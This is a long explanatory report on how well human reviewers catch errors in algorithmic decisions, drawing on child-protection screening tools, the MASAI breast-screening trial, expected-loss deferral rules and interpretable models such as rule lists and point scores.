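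A field study of recruitment in Denmark had a more encouraging result. Recruiters at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for candidates to contact. Since 2023 they have first seen a list of suggestions from a model that reads the job advertisement and the CVs, which they can use or skip. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies and compared how often women and men with suitable qualifications were selected. Recruiters working alone selected women and men more evenly than the model did alone. Selection was most even when recruiters looked through the model's suggestions and then searched for more candidates themselves.

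The recruiters' own searches may have found suitable people whom the model had ranked too low. A clerk who can only approve or reject a flag cannot search for cases the model missed. The recruiters were probably not correcting the model's bias on purpose, because the database hides candidates' names, photographs and gender. However, they chose which vacancies to use the list for, partly according to the difficulty of the job and the industry, so the vacancies may explain some of the difference. Kaya also works for Jobindex. A list with a fair balance of women and men can still contain unsuitable candidates, so the study does not measure how often recruiters caught the model's errors.

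Better advice can also make reviewers less careful, which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua called "falling asleep at the wheel". Kaya and Bogers describe his experiment, in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a better AI.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The best field evidence on whether staff catch a model's errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls the county's hotline to report that a child may be at risk, a screener decides whether to send an investigator to the family. The law requires an investigation of some allegations, such as physical injury or sexual abuse, but most calls mainly concern neglect, which the screener can choose not to investigate.

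In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help with that choice. It uses records of the household's past contact with child protection, the courts, the jail and other services, and it does not use race. It estimates how likely a court is to remove the child from home within two years, and presents the result as a score from 1 to 20. The early version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. If a household has several children, the screener sees only the highest score.

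When a case gets one of the highest scores, the screener receives a notice that it should be investigated, and needs a supervisor's approval to decline the investigation. The investigator who visits the family does not see the score.

After the launch, the county discovered that a software fault had caused database queries to return incorrect zeros for some of the facts the model uses, so screeners had seen incorrect scores. Most were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. Researchers could never deliberately give staff false scores about real children, so the accident was a rare chance to study how staff respond to them. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and examined 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction in which the screener had a real choice.

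Screeners paid attention to the tool. Of the calls that would have qualified for the default on the recalculated score, they investigated 58% before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards. The total share of calls they investigated stayed at about 45%, so the tool changed which families they chose. But they did not follow it blindly, since they investigated 66% of all calls that carried the default notice and only 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

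Screeners overrode 43% of the mistaken notices and declined 29% of the calls that deserved a notice. The gap of 14 percentage points suggests that they could tell mistaken notices from correct ones, but not very well. If reviewers in the worked example rejected wrong and right flags at these rates, they would clear about 421 of the 980 wrong flags and 46 of the 160 right ones. The share of remaining flags that are correct would rise from 14% to only about 17%. This is a rough illustration of the scale, because benefit claims differ from calls about children, and a screener may have good reason to decline a call that deserves a high score.

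Staff were much better at catching errors when the displayed score was too low than when it was too high. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They also seem to have chosen well, since investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Scores that were too high made little difference to screeners' decisions except near the top of the scale.

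De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the job helped screeners catch the errors. Screeners heard the caller's account and could look up the original records, which still held the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the researchers wonder whether newer staff would do as well. Screeners apparently corrected individual cases without realising that the software was faulty, so an agency that relies on overrides alone could leave a fault in place for a long time.

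**Racial disparities.** The same study found that the tool had not significantly changed racial gaps by the end of 2017. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) analyzed 79,725 calls from 2010 to 2019 and found that the gaps narrowed. Before the tool was introduced, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a call if it involved a Black child. Afterwards, this gap shrank by 3.3 points, or 31%. The gap in how often children were removed from home within three months shrank by an estimated 1.7 points, or 48%, although the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

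The gap in investigations narrowed most where screeners had the least freedom to override the tool. Among calls with scores of 18 to 20, most of which carried the default, the gap fell by 65% and stayed lower. Across all calls, it fell sharply in the year the tool was introduced and then partly returned. This suggests that part of the original gap came from screeners' discretion, and that making the tool harder to override reduced the gap.

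Cheng and colleagues seem to credit the staff instead. As *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) describes their analysis, the tool alone would have produced a 20% disparity in investigations between Black and white children, which workers reduced to 9% by considering each case as a whole and allowing for the model's limits. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this comparison is hypothetical because the county never meant the tool to decide by itself. The two findings are still compatible, because staff with the tool may have treated families more equally than either staff or the tool would have alone.

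A smaller gap is no benefit if the county achieves it by investigating the wrong families, so Rittenhouse and colleagues also looked at two signs of error. The first, the rate at which screeners declined a call and a child then entered foster care within six months, fell by 22% for white families and 11% for Black families. The second, the rate of investigations that confirmed no allegation, fell by 18% for both. Both results compare the periods before and after the tool's introduction, so other changes in the county could have contributed. The researchers also have a stake in the findings, since Vaithianathan helped to develop tools of this kind and leads a research programme on them with Putnam-Hornstein.

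### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills avoided the problem of comparing different periods by running a randomised trial in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. A similar tool, built by Vaithianathan and colleagues, gave each child a score from 1 to 20. Staff could see the scores for about half of the households, chosen at random, and saw no scores for the rest.

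Teams of about five social workers decided whether to investigate each allegation. They read it out, looked up the model's score if it was available, and talked until they agreed. Using the score was voluntary, and they used it in at least 73% of the cases where they could. They knew that the model relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and had no information about the new allegation.

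The researchers combined six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect into an index of harm. Children whose score was available had slightly less harm on this index afterwards, by 0.05 standard deviations. They also had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries. This evidence is only suggestive. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time for the index (p = 0.046) and about 7% of the time for injuries. The researchers chose the six measures in advance, but not the way they combined them. Most of the other combinations they tried gave similar results, but a simple count of relevant visits gave a weaker one.

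The teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often than before. They investigated about 30% of children with or without the tool, and the score had almost no relation to whom they picked. Yet they seem to have picked better with the tool, since investigators found injuries more often and the children whom teams decided not to investigate later suffered less harm. The score summarised the family's history, which may have helped by leaving teams more time to think about the new allegation. With the score available, they wrote more in their notes about custody, siblings and what had changed since earlier reports.

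In this case, the model may have helped people catch their own errors. Among children who scored 20 and whom teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and about 0.1 above with it. Requiring teams to investigate every child with a high score would have gained the county little more and led to many more investigations.

Grimon and Mills also conclude that people with the tool probably did better than the tool would have done alone. The trial could not test this directly, because state law forbids leaving the decision to a score. Instead, they estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favoured the tool. The teams did better than this estimate, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The evidence that people improved on the tool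 is therefore weaker than the evidence that they benefited from using it.

### What caseworkers say about the score

For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues recorded and transcribed 41 team meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado, which uses another version of the tool. Only some of the teams, chosen at random, could see the scores. These teams were supposed to discuss each report first, then consider the score in making their final decision.

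The score changed only two decisions. In both, the team had planned not to open an investigation and became more cautious after seeing a high score. The researchers found no significant relation between scores and decisions overall. One caseworker said of a surprising score that "it doesn't really actually change my mind necessarily". Teams found scores in the middle of the range useless, because a team could not tell from a 12 whether to investigate.

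When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they looked for a reason to discount it. Sometimes they were right, as when they pointed out that the tool could not account for an injury in the new report. At other times they misunderstood the tool. They expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the Douglas County version did not use criminal records. A reviewer who is wrong about which facts a model uses may count a fact twice, or leave it out because they assume the score already includes it.

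The team never questioned the score when it agreed with them. If the team and the model make the same mistake, perhaps because both give too much weight to a family's history, their agreement will make the team more confident and nobody will recheck the decision.

In these transcripts, the tool seems to have had almost no effect, and Eiermann and colleagues mention other studies, including the Dane County trial, in which the effects of risk scores were uneven, modest or statistically insignificant. But in the larger Colorado trial, teams' decisions also had little relation to the score, and the children still seem to have benefited. The Douglas County researchers studied teams' decisions without following what later happened to the children, so they could not have detected such a benefit. When teams see the score may also matter. A team that has already reached a decision has a reason to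 defend it, whereas the teams in the Colorado trial saw the score before they finished deliberating.

### Why the results differ

Reviewers do better when they have information the model lacks. Screeners in Allegheny County heard the call, and the Colorado teams read the new allegation. By contrast, a loan officer who sees only the application form the model uses has little basis for correcting it. Grimon and Mills cite 2024 research by Vaccaro and colleagues, which suggests that people and AI work best together when the person is better at the task than the algorithm and knows where that advantage lies. If so, giving a model more data could make it more accurate and its reviewers less useful. Grimon and Mills suggest that agencies might reserve some information for staff. That makes sense only if staff will use it well, because the model will be less accurate without it.

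Whether reviewers catch an error also depends on how visible it is. Allegheny's software fault left a contradiction between the score and the records, which a careful screener could find. But a model can also use correct records and still wrongly predict what a family will do next year, and then the file may contain no sign of the error. The study of the software fault provides little evidence about whether reviewers catch such errors, although they are probably most of the errors a working model makes.

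Allegheny's staff noticed scores that were too low more readily than scores that were too high. The difference may come from what callers report. A caller who describes a frightened child with bruises gives the screener a strong reason to doubt a low score, but one who describes nothing serious gives only a weak reason to doubt a high score, because many dangerous homes look ordinary from outside. If the same holds elsewhere, reviewers will be better at adding cases that a model missed than at clearing people it wrongly flagged, even though most review procedures ask them to do the latter.

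Researchers also disagree about what counts as a correct decision, because they often see the outcome for only some of the people involved. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 defendants and a judge detains them all. Nobody can observe how many would have missed a court date or committed an offence if released. Needless detentions therefore go unseen, whereas everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone against the tool's advice and that person reoffends. One way to address this is to compare judges who are randomly assigned similar cases but release different numbers of people, though many agencies do not assign cases at random.

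The child protection studies deal with this problem in different ways. De-Arteaga and colleagues treat the recalculated score as the right answer. This shows whether screeners noticed the software fault, but a screener who agreed with a recalculated score that was wrong about a family still counts as a success. Rittenhouse and colleagues use removals into foster care, which depend on officials' decisions as well as on what happened in the home. If nobody investigates a family, officials may never find the abuse, and the case will not count as a miss.

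Hospital records have the advantage of covering children whether or not anyone investigated their families, and random assignment made the two groups in the Colorado trial comparable. But much neglect never leads to a hospital visit, and an average across thousands of children cannot show which individual decisions were right.

Reviewers lack the same information as researchers. After Allegheny's screeners made a recommendation, they did not learn what happened to the family, whether or not anyone investigated, so they had little chance to find out which of their judgements were wrong.

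## How to design review that can change decisions

Screeners in Allegheny County could overrule the score, yet they followed 57% of the notices that appeared by mistake. Giving staff the final decision is not enough, so an institution that wants review to change decisions must also design their work to support that review.

### What a reviewer needs

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The person must have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of themselves (not exhausted, for example) and want to do the job properly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) turns the first two conditions into questions an agency can ask about its own procedures. Its framework is an untested proposal, though the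 paper works through examples from hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis.

Reviewers need more than an override button to be able to intervene. Gaube and colleagues say this also depends on authority, skill and willingness, and on whether intervening is practicable given the effort and cost. Suppose a clerk can accept a flag with one click but must write a page of reasons to reject it. The clerk has full authority to reject the flag but will probably accept it on a busy afternoon. Requiring reasons for either decision would remove this bias towards accepting, but it would add paperwork.

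To understand a case, a reviewer must be able to get the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. For example, a payroll record might show that a Child Benefit claimant still works in the UK, but the clerk may have no access to it, overlook it among twenty other fields, or mistake a month of unpaid leave for a move abroad. These failures need different fixes. Training, for example, doesn't help a clerk who can't open the record.

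Reviewers also need some information that the model lacks, such as what Allegheny's screeners heard from the caller. They must still be able to judge a case unaided, or they have no independent opinion to offer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a colonoscopy study in which doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterward. The study compared two periods, so something else may have caused the drop. Still, having staff decide some cases without the model seems a sensible precaution.

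Time and motivation are harder to supply. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that deadlines and productivity targets can make it rational for an official to accept whatever the system produces. In a study by Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, eight university tutors spent three months reviewing an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. They disliked the repetition and couldn't tell whether their corrections changed anything. A filter for choosing which conversations to read made the work more interesting, but no interface change could make their corrections matter more, since the lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once. The study was small and took place in a statistics course rather than a benefits office, but Allegheny's screeners were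 in a similar position because they never learned how their cases turned out.

### How many hours review takes

The model in the worked example flags 1,140 claims. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each takes 380 hours. One clerk working 35 hours a week would need nearly eleven weeks, but the batch clerk described earlier had one week.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, which is about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

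An agency that can't find 380 hours for review has to shorten the reviews, flag fewer cases or let a queue build up. If one clerk does all the reviews and the agency holds each payment until the clerk has reviewed the flag, the last honest claimant in the queue waits eleven weeks for money that was due at the start.

A quick check at the beginning can save more time than it takes. In HMRC's pilot, checking payroll records cleared 27% of the people who turned out to be eligible. If a two-minute check did equally well here, it would take 38 hours in total and clear about 265 of the 980 wrong flags. That would save 88 hours of full review, and the people cleared would get their answer sooner.

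### Choosing which cases go to a person

Deferral is a rule that sends chosen cases to a person and leaves the rest to the model. The usual form of the rule compares expected losses, where an expected loss is the cost of a mistake multiplied by its probability. A case goes to a person when

**model's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of review.**

To use the rule, an agency has to put a price on each kind of mistake and know its reviewers' error rates and the cost of a review. In this invented example, stopping an honest claimant's payment does £400 of harm and paying an incorrect claim loses £600. Reviewers let through 20% of incorrect claims and stop 5% of correct ones, and a 20-minute review costs £10.

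Now take a claim to which the model gives a 14% chance of being incorrect. Paying it has an expected loss of 14% of £600, or £84. Stopping it has an expected loss of 86% of £400, or £344, so the model on its own would pay. A reviewer's expected loss is (14% × 20% × £600) + (86% × 5% × £400), which comes to £34. Adding the £10 for the review gives £44. This is less than £84, so the claim goes to a person. The same calculation for other scores gives:

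| Chance that the claim is incorrect | Model's choice | Expected loss, model alone | Expected loss with review, plus its cost | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Pay | £12 | £32 | Model |
| 14% | Pay | £84 | £44 | Person |
| 50% | Stop | £200 | £80 | Person |
| 90% | Stop | £40 | £120 | Model |

At these prices, people review every claim scored between 6% and 74%. If they can't review them all, they should start with the claims where review saves the most. Review saves £120 on the claim scored 50%, but only £40 on the claim scored 14%.

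In the bottom row, the model stops a payment and nobody looks at the file. Article 22 restricts decisions of this kind. An agency could instead use the rule only to choose which claims to pay without a check, and have a person examine every proposed stop.

The rule fails when the model is confidently wrong, because it relies on the model's estimate of how likely a mistake is. For example, a family might fly out of Northern Ireland and come home through Dublin. The model puts the chance that their claim is incorrect at 90%, but for families like theirs the true chance is 5%. The rule therefore puts the expected loss from an automatic stop at £40 and does not send the file to staff for review. The true expected loss is 95% of £400, or £380, compared with £35 if staff had reviewed the file.

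Even better reviewers can't correct the model's confident errors if those cases never reach them. To find these errors, the agency can send staff a random sample of the cases that the model is sure about, and compare scores with outcomes for different groups of claimants. It can also refer any case that looks unlike the training data, whatever its score. Gaube and colleagues include this kind of mismatch among the warning signs that overseers should be able to see. The agency also needs to check reviewers' error rates, because staff who receive only difficult cases may make more mistakes than they did on the ordinary mix.

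### What each design fixes

One remedy for deference is to ask reviewers to judge a case before they see the score, so the score can't sway that judgment. Green lists this among the more promising ideas. It doesn't prevent mistakes that the person and the model would both make, and a team that has already decided may defend its decision, as the caseworkers in Douglas County tended to do.

A second independent reader helps with ordinary oversights. If two people each catch 40% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 64%. In practice the gain is usually smaller because their misses are related, since a subtle error is hard for everyone to see. European guidelines for breast screening recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, and Lång (2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people than single reading. Double reading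 also greatly increases the workload and can produce more false alarms. Two reviewers may also each rely on the other to be careful, a risk Gaube and colleagues noticed when they mapped a hiring process with two designated overseers.

Neither design covers the cases that the model did not flag. In the worked example, 40 of the 8,860 unflagged claims are incorrect, so a clerk choosing files at random would read about 220 of them, or 74 hours of work, for each incorrect claim found. Random review is therefore useful mainly for estimating how many incorrect claims the model misses.

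A second signal can help reviewers choose which cases to re-examine. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a British study in which radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI tool's result, so the two assessments were independent. If the radiologists cleared a woman whom the tool would have recalled, two or three senior readers looked again with the suspicious areas marked. A different kind of test can add more than another look at the same image. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that, among women with clear mammograms but high AI risk scores, those who also had an MRI scan had less than a fifth of the rate of "early detection failure" found in those who did not.

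Some errors don't show up in any single file. Allegheny's screeners corrected individual scores without realising that the software was faulty, and a loan officer can't see discrimination in one application. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into separate layers:

- **Real-time oversight** concerns single cases. A radiologist corrects an AI-generated report about one patient.
- **Systemic oversight** looks for patterns across cases. A developer who sees performance slipping over many scans can retrain the model or change how staff use it.
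- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual duties. A hospital's compliance officer might use patients' reports to insist on retraining.

Staff who find a problem they can't solve should be able to escalate it to another layer of review. In Allegheny, staff could have been given a way to report scores that contradicted the records, and someone could have been assigned to count the reports. A cluster of reports might have exposed the fault. Each layer is a role, so one person can hold several, but an official who audits their own overrides is unlikely to be very critical.

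Without a systemic layer of review, a poor model can stay in use for a long time. Sánchez describes a hospital model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Routine use had not revealed the model's weakness, but when researchers tested it independently, its AUC was only 0.63 (0.5 is guessing).

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested a way to divide reading work in Sweden's breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists detect suspicious findings. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial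 intelligence model for screen-reading*. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the score could not clear a woman on its own.

Sánchez reports that radiologists using AI software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and did 44% less reading. False positives occurred in 1.5% of women screened with the software and 1.4% of the control group, according to Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*.

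The extra cancers that screening finds might never have caused trouble, so a tougher measure is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. This difference, which news reports described as a 12% reduction, could easily be chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial did show that the interval cancer rate was not more than 20% higher with the software, the margin its designers had chosen in advance. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly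 cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

I would expect trouble mainly from cancers in images with a low score.

*Performance across different versions* found in a retrospective comparison that the software version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, but to only 45% of interval cancers, which surfaced later. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers but did no better on interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the women with interval cancers in that comparison would have had a single reader, though some of those cancers may not have been visible to anyone at the time.

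The trial can't separate the effect of dividing up the reading from the effect of the detection support. It also took place in one country with one type of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*. None of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer.

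Other trials have divided the work between AI and readers differently. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes one in which AI replaced one of two radiologists without reducing detection, and a Korean study in which readers working alone detected 13.8% more cancers with AI support. The review advises against averaging these results with MASAI's because the trials addressed different questions. In November 2026 England began a larger trial at 30 sites, according to The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

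Cutting the work of reading screening mammograms by 44% may save a smaller share of staff time. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* reports that this reading takes up only 9% of the relevant radiologists' working days in Norway, so a 44% cut would free about 4% of their time.

A benefits agency could similarly have one person read most files and two people read the riskiest. The results would be harder to check, because incorrect claims, unlike most missed cancers, may never come to light. Mistakes might also do harm sooner, because some agencies stop payments before investigating, whereas a woman with a suspicious mammogram has further tests before anyone treats her.

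### Measuring review with planted errors

An agency can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting some. It takes closed cases with known right answers, attaches a wrong flag to some of them and mixes them into the reviewers' queue. Staff should know that tests take place but not which files are tests, and no decision on a test file should reach a real claimant. Spatola recommends testing whether users still detect a model's failures after long exposure to it. In his research, people who had come to rely on a system were worse at noticing even obvious errors.

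Suppose reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors. The catch rate is 40%, but with so few files the true rate could be quite different. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For a measured rate *r* in *n* files, its 95% limits are

[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

Here the interval runs from about 28% to 54%. In the worked example, a catch rate of 40% would leave 588 of the 980 wrong flags uncorrected, but the number could be anywhere from about 450 to 710 within that interval. A test with 200 files and 80 catches would narrow the interval to between 33% and 47%, but it would take 67 hours of reviewers' time instead of 17.

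The test should also include correct flags, to show how often reviewers reject those. The result still applies only to the kinds of error the agency planted, which may not include wrong predictions that can't be detected from the file. Planting too many errors could also make staff more alert than they normally are. Telling reviewers afterwards which errors they missed would help them learn.

### Evidence before adoption

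Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm, and the human review planned for it, before adopting it. He would ban some uses outright, including facial recognition by police. For the rest, the human role would depend on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trustworthiness depends on rigorous testing, openness to inspection and the stakes of the decision. A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that need little discretion. People alone should decide when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, people should also decide without the algorithm unless research shows that it helps them.

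Green suggests that an agency test whether its staff can oversee an algorithm by starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then repeating them with practitioners. If the results are good, the agency could adopt the algorithm but would have to keep monitoring it, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

Green also wants public approval, which has precedents. Since 2018, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have had to publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it.

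One objection to experiments is that they take staff away from their cases, and a small agency may have nobody who can run one. Laboratory results also may not carry over to real work, so the agency could pay for a test and still not know how its reviewers will behave.

Delay is a more serious objection. MASAI enrolled its first participants in April 2021 and published its final results almost five years later, and the software already has a newer version. An agency that insisted on evidence of this quality might always be testing an outdated model. Delay also hurts people if the existing process is worse. If the Colorado tool does reduce injuries to children, then each month without it, some children suffer injuries it could have prevented.

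But Green's proposal doesn't require a trial as large as MASAI. A test with 50 planted errors takes 17 hours of reviewers' time and would show an agency whether its reviewers miss most of the mistakes it already knows how to look for. If the reviewers pass, the agency could then introduce the model in randomly chosen offices, so that some people benefit while it gathers better evidence.

The evidence has to concern the process that the agency will run. After its pilot, HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process for the full rollout. Testing the changed version for a few weeks would have delayed the savings, but it could have spared many eligible claimants a suspended payment.

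## What an interpretable model is and how one is built

A clerk with 20 minutes to review a flagged claim can use the time better if she knows why the model flagged it. If the model is a short list of rules, she can see which rule applied and first check the fact that triggered it. With only a score of 0.87, she has to search the whole file.

### Limits on a model's form

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defines an interpretable model as one whose form is limited so that it is useful to someone or fits what people already know about the subject. For example, builders might allow only six inputs, or require that predicted risk never falls as the number of past offences rises. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who has helped develop many such models, thinks no single definition can serve every field, because the right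 limits depend on the users and the task. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) proposes a formal theory but treats the exact conditions as an open question. For decisions about people, a workable definition is a model simple enough for its users to follow how it reaches each output.

Publishing a model doesn't make it interpretable. If an agency published all million weights of a neural network, a claimant still wouldn't understand its decisions. Even a simple formula is a black box to outsiders if its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, seems to be an example. According to Rudin, its documentation indicates that people could interpret the model if the company released it.

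In an interpretable model, the reasons a person reads are the calculation that produced the output. With a black box, a separate method can explain the output afterwards, with a statement such as "declined mainly because of existing debt". This post-hoc explanation is an approximation and may rely on different inputs from those the black box uses.

**A decision tree with 500 leaves.** A decision tree is a branching series of questions, and each branch ends in a prediction called a leaf. If the branches are about equally long, nine yes-or-no questions are enough to reach any of the 500 leaves, so a claimant could follow the reasons for her own result. But an auditor who wants to know how the tree treats part-time workers may have to read hundreds of branches. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) calls a model fully interpretable if people can understand its whole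 calculation, and only partially interpretable if they can understand its predictions but not the model. The claimant can interpret the tree in the partial sense, but it is hardly interpretable for the auditor. Its reasons may also rest on very little evidence. If an agency built it from the 10,000 claims in the worked example, the average leaf would contain 20 claims, and most leaves would contain no wrongly paid claims.

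A linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, is not interpretable if people cannot understand its inputs. Suppose a benefits model calculates risk as 2 × A − 3 × B, where A and B are each a mixture of 400 figures from the claimant's bank records. Anyone can do the arithmetic, but nobody can say what a high A means or check whether A is right. This model fails the definition despite having only two terms, so the limits must apply to the inputs as well as the formula. In lecture slides with the same title as her paper, Rudin contrasts readable inputs, such as age or the number of past strokes, with pixels and fragments of sound, which mean nothing individually.

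A smaller model isn't always easier for people to accept. Rudin and colleagues cite research suggesting that people resist very simple accounts of complicated matters. They propose that a lender might build several small models, such as one for the applicant's default history and another for length of credit, and combine their results.

### Points, rules and curves

Doctors have long used point scores. CHADS₂ estimates the risk of a stroke by giving one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for an earlier stroke. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) gives the risk as 1.9% for a patient with no points and 18.2% for one with all six. A panel of experts chose these points. Officials have used such scores since at least 1928, when a parole score in Illinois added points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant".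 A readable model can contain its designers' prejudices, though anyone who reads it can see them.

A rule list is a series of if-then statements in a fixed order, in which the first rule that applies decides the case. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used an algorithm called CORELS to produce this one from Florida court data:

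1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict reoffending within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict reoffending.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict reoffending.
4. Otherwise, predict no reoffending.

Under these rules, a 19-year-old man with no record is predicted to reoffend, while a 30-year-old with three prior offences is not. A court might find that unacceptable, and it can see the problem without a statistician's help. Every rule list is also a decision tree in which each rule either gives a prediction or passes the case to the next rule.

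An additive model adds up a contribution from each input, as a point score does, but each contribution can follow a curve:

**log-odds of the outcome = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)**

The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Each x is an input, b is a constant, and each f is a function that users can see as a curve on a chart. In a benefits model, for instance, a curve might show risk falling steeply during the first year of a claim and then levelling off, which a single weight can't express. *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (2021) describes limits that keep these curves readable. Builders can require a curve to be smooth, or to only rise or only fall where experts advise it.

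Additive models have trouble when the meaning of one input depends on another. In HMRC's Child Benefit checks, a missing return flight meant little if the claimant was on a British payroll. A purely additive model would subtract the same amount for the payroll record whatever the travel data showed. Builders can add a term for a pair of inputs, but users then have to read a surface on a graph instead of a line. Rudin and colleagues suggest additive models for continuous measurements, such as those in large medical datasets, and trees or rules for categories that combine in complicated ways. Point scores suit people who need to memorise the model.

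### The training objective

Algorithms that build small models generally solve some version of this problem:

**minimise (1/n) × Σ loss(f, case i) + λ × size(f)**

Here f is a candidate model and n is the number of past cases used to train it. The loss measures how wrong the model is about one case, so the first term is the average error. For a rule list, the loss can be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. For a point score, it is usually the logistic loss, which is larger when the model gave the actual outcome a lower probability. Size might be the number of rules, leaves or items. Builders can also add hard constraints, such as a maximum of six items.

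The number λ (lambda) sets how much accuracy the builders will give up for a smaller model. If λ is 0.01, a rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point, or 100 of the 10,000 claims in the worked example.

This can be bad for small groups. A rule that applies to fewer than 100 claims can't correct 100 mistakes, so the algorithm will never add it. Families who fly out of Northern Ireland and return by land might need their own rule, but if there are only 60 of them, the algorithm won't add one, however often the model is wrong about them. Builders can lower λ or add an exception by hand if they know the group exists.

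The choice of loss matters just as much. In the worked example, flagging nothing is more accurate than using the model, so an algorithm that minimizes only the number of mistakes would pay everyone. Even without the size penalty, the model does better than flagging nothing only if missing a wrongly paid claim counts as more than about six wrong flags. Angelino and colleagues warn that CORELS doesn't account for the consequences of the two kinds of mistake. They also warn that its models can't be used to set policy, partly for this reason and partly because the models don't show what causes the outcome.

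### Searching for the best small model

The best short list of rules is surprisingly hard to find because there are so many candidates. With 100 possible conditions, there are about 970,000 ordered lists of three and 9 billion of five. The best point score is no easier to find. There are more than 8 trillion ways to choose six inputs out of 24 and give each a whole-number weight between −10 and 10.

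The traditional shortcut is a greedy algorithm, which picks the most helpful question at each step and never revisits earlier choices. Rudin and colleagues report that CART, a widely used greedy method from 1984, built a 16-leaf tree that classified about 69% of new cases correctly in a small standard test. A full search found a nine-leaf tree that classified about 73% correctly. A builder who had only the greedy tree couldn't have known that a smaller, more accurate one existed.

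CORELS avoids checking every list by calculating a bound, the best result that any list with a given beginning could achieve. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best list so far has three rules and a 12% error rate, so its total is 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15. The algorithm now considers lists that begin with a particular pair of rules, and those two rules alone get 14% of all cases wrong. Later rules can't correct those cases, because the first rule that applies decides. Every list with this beginning must therefore total at least 0.14 + 0.02 = 0.16, which is worse than 0.15. With 100 conditions, this one comparison eliminates more than 920,000 longer lists of up to five rules.

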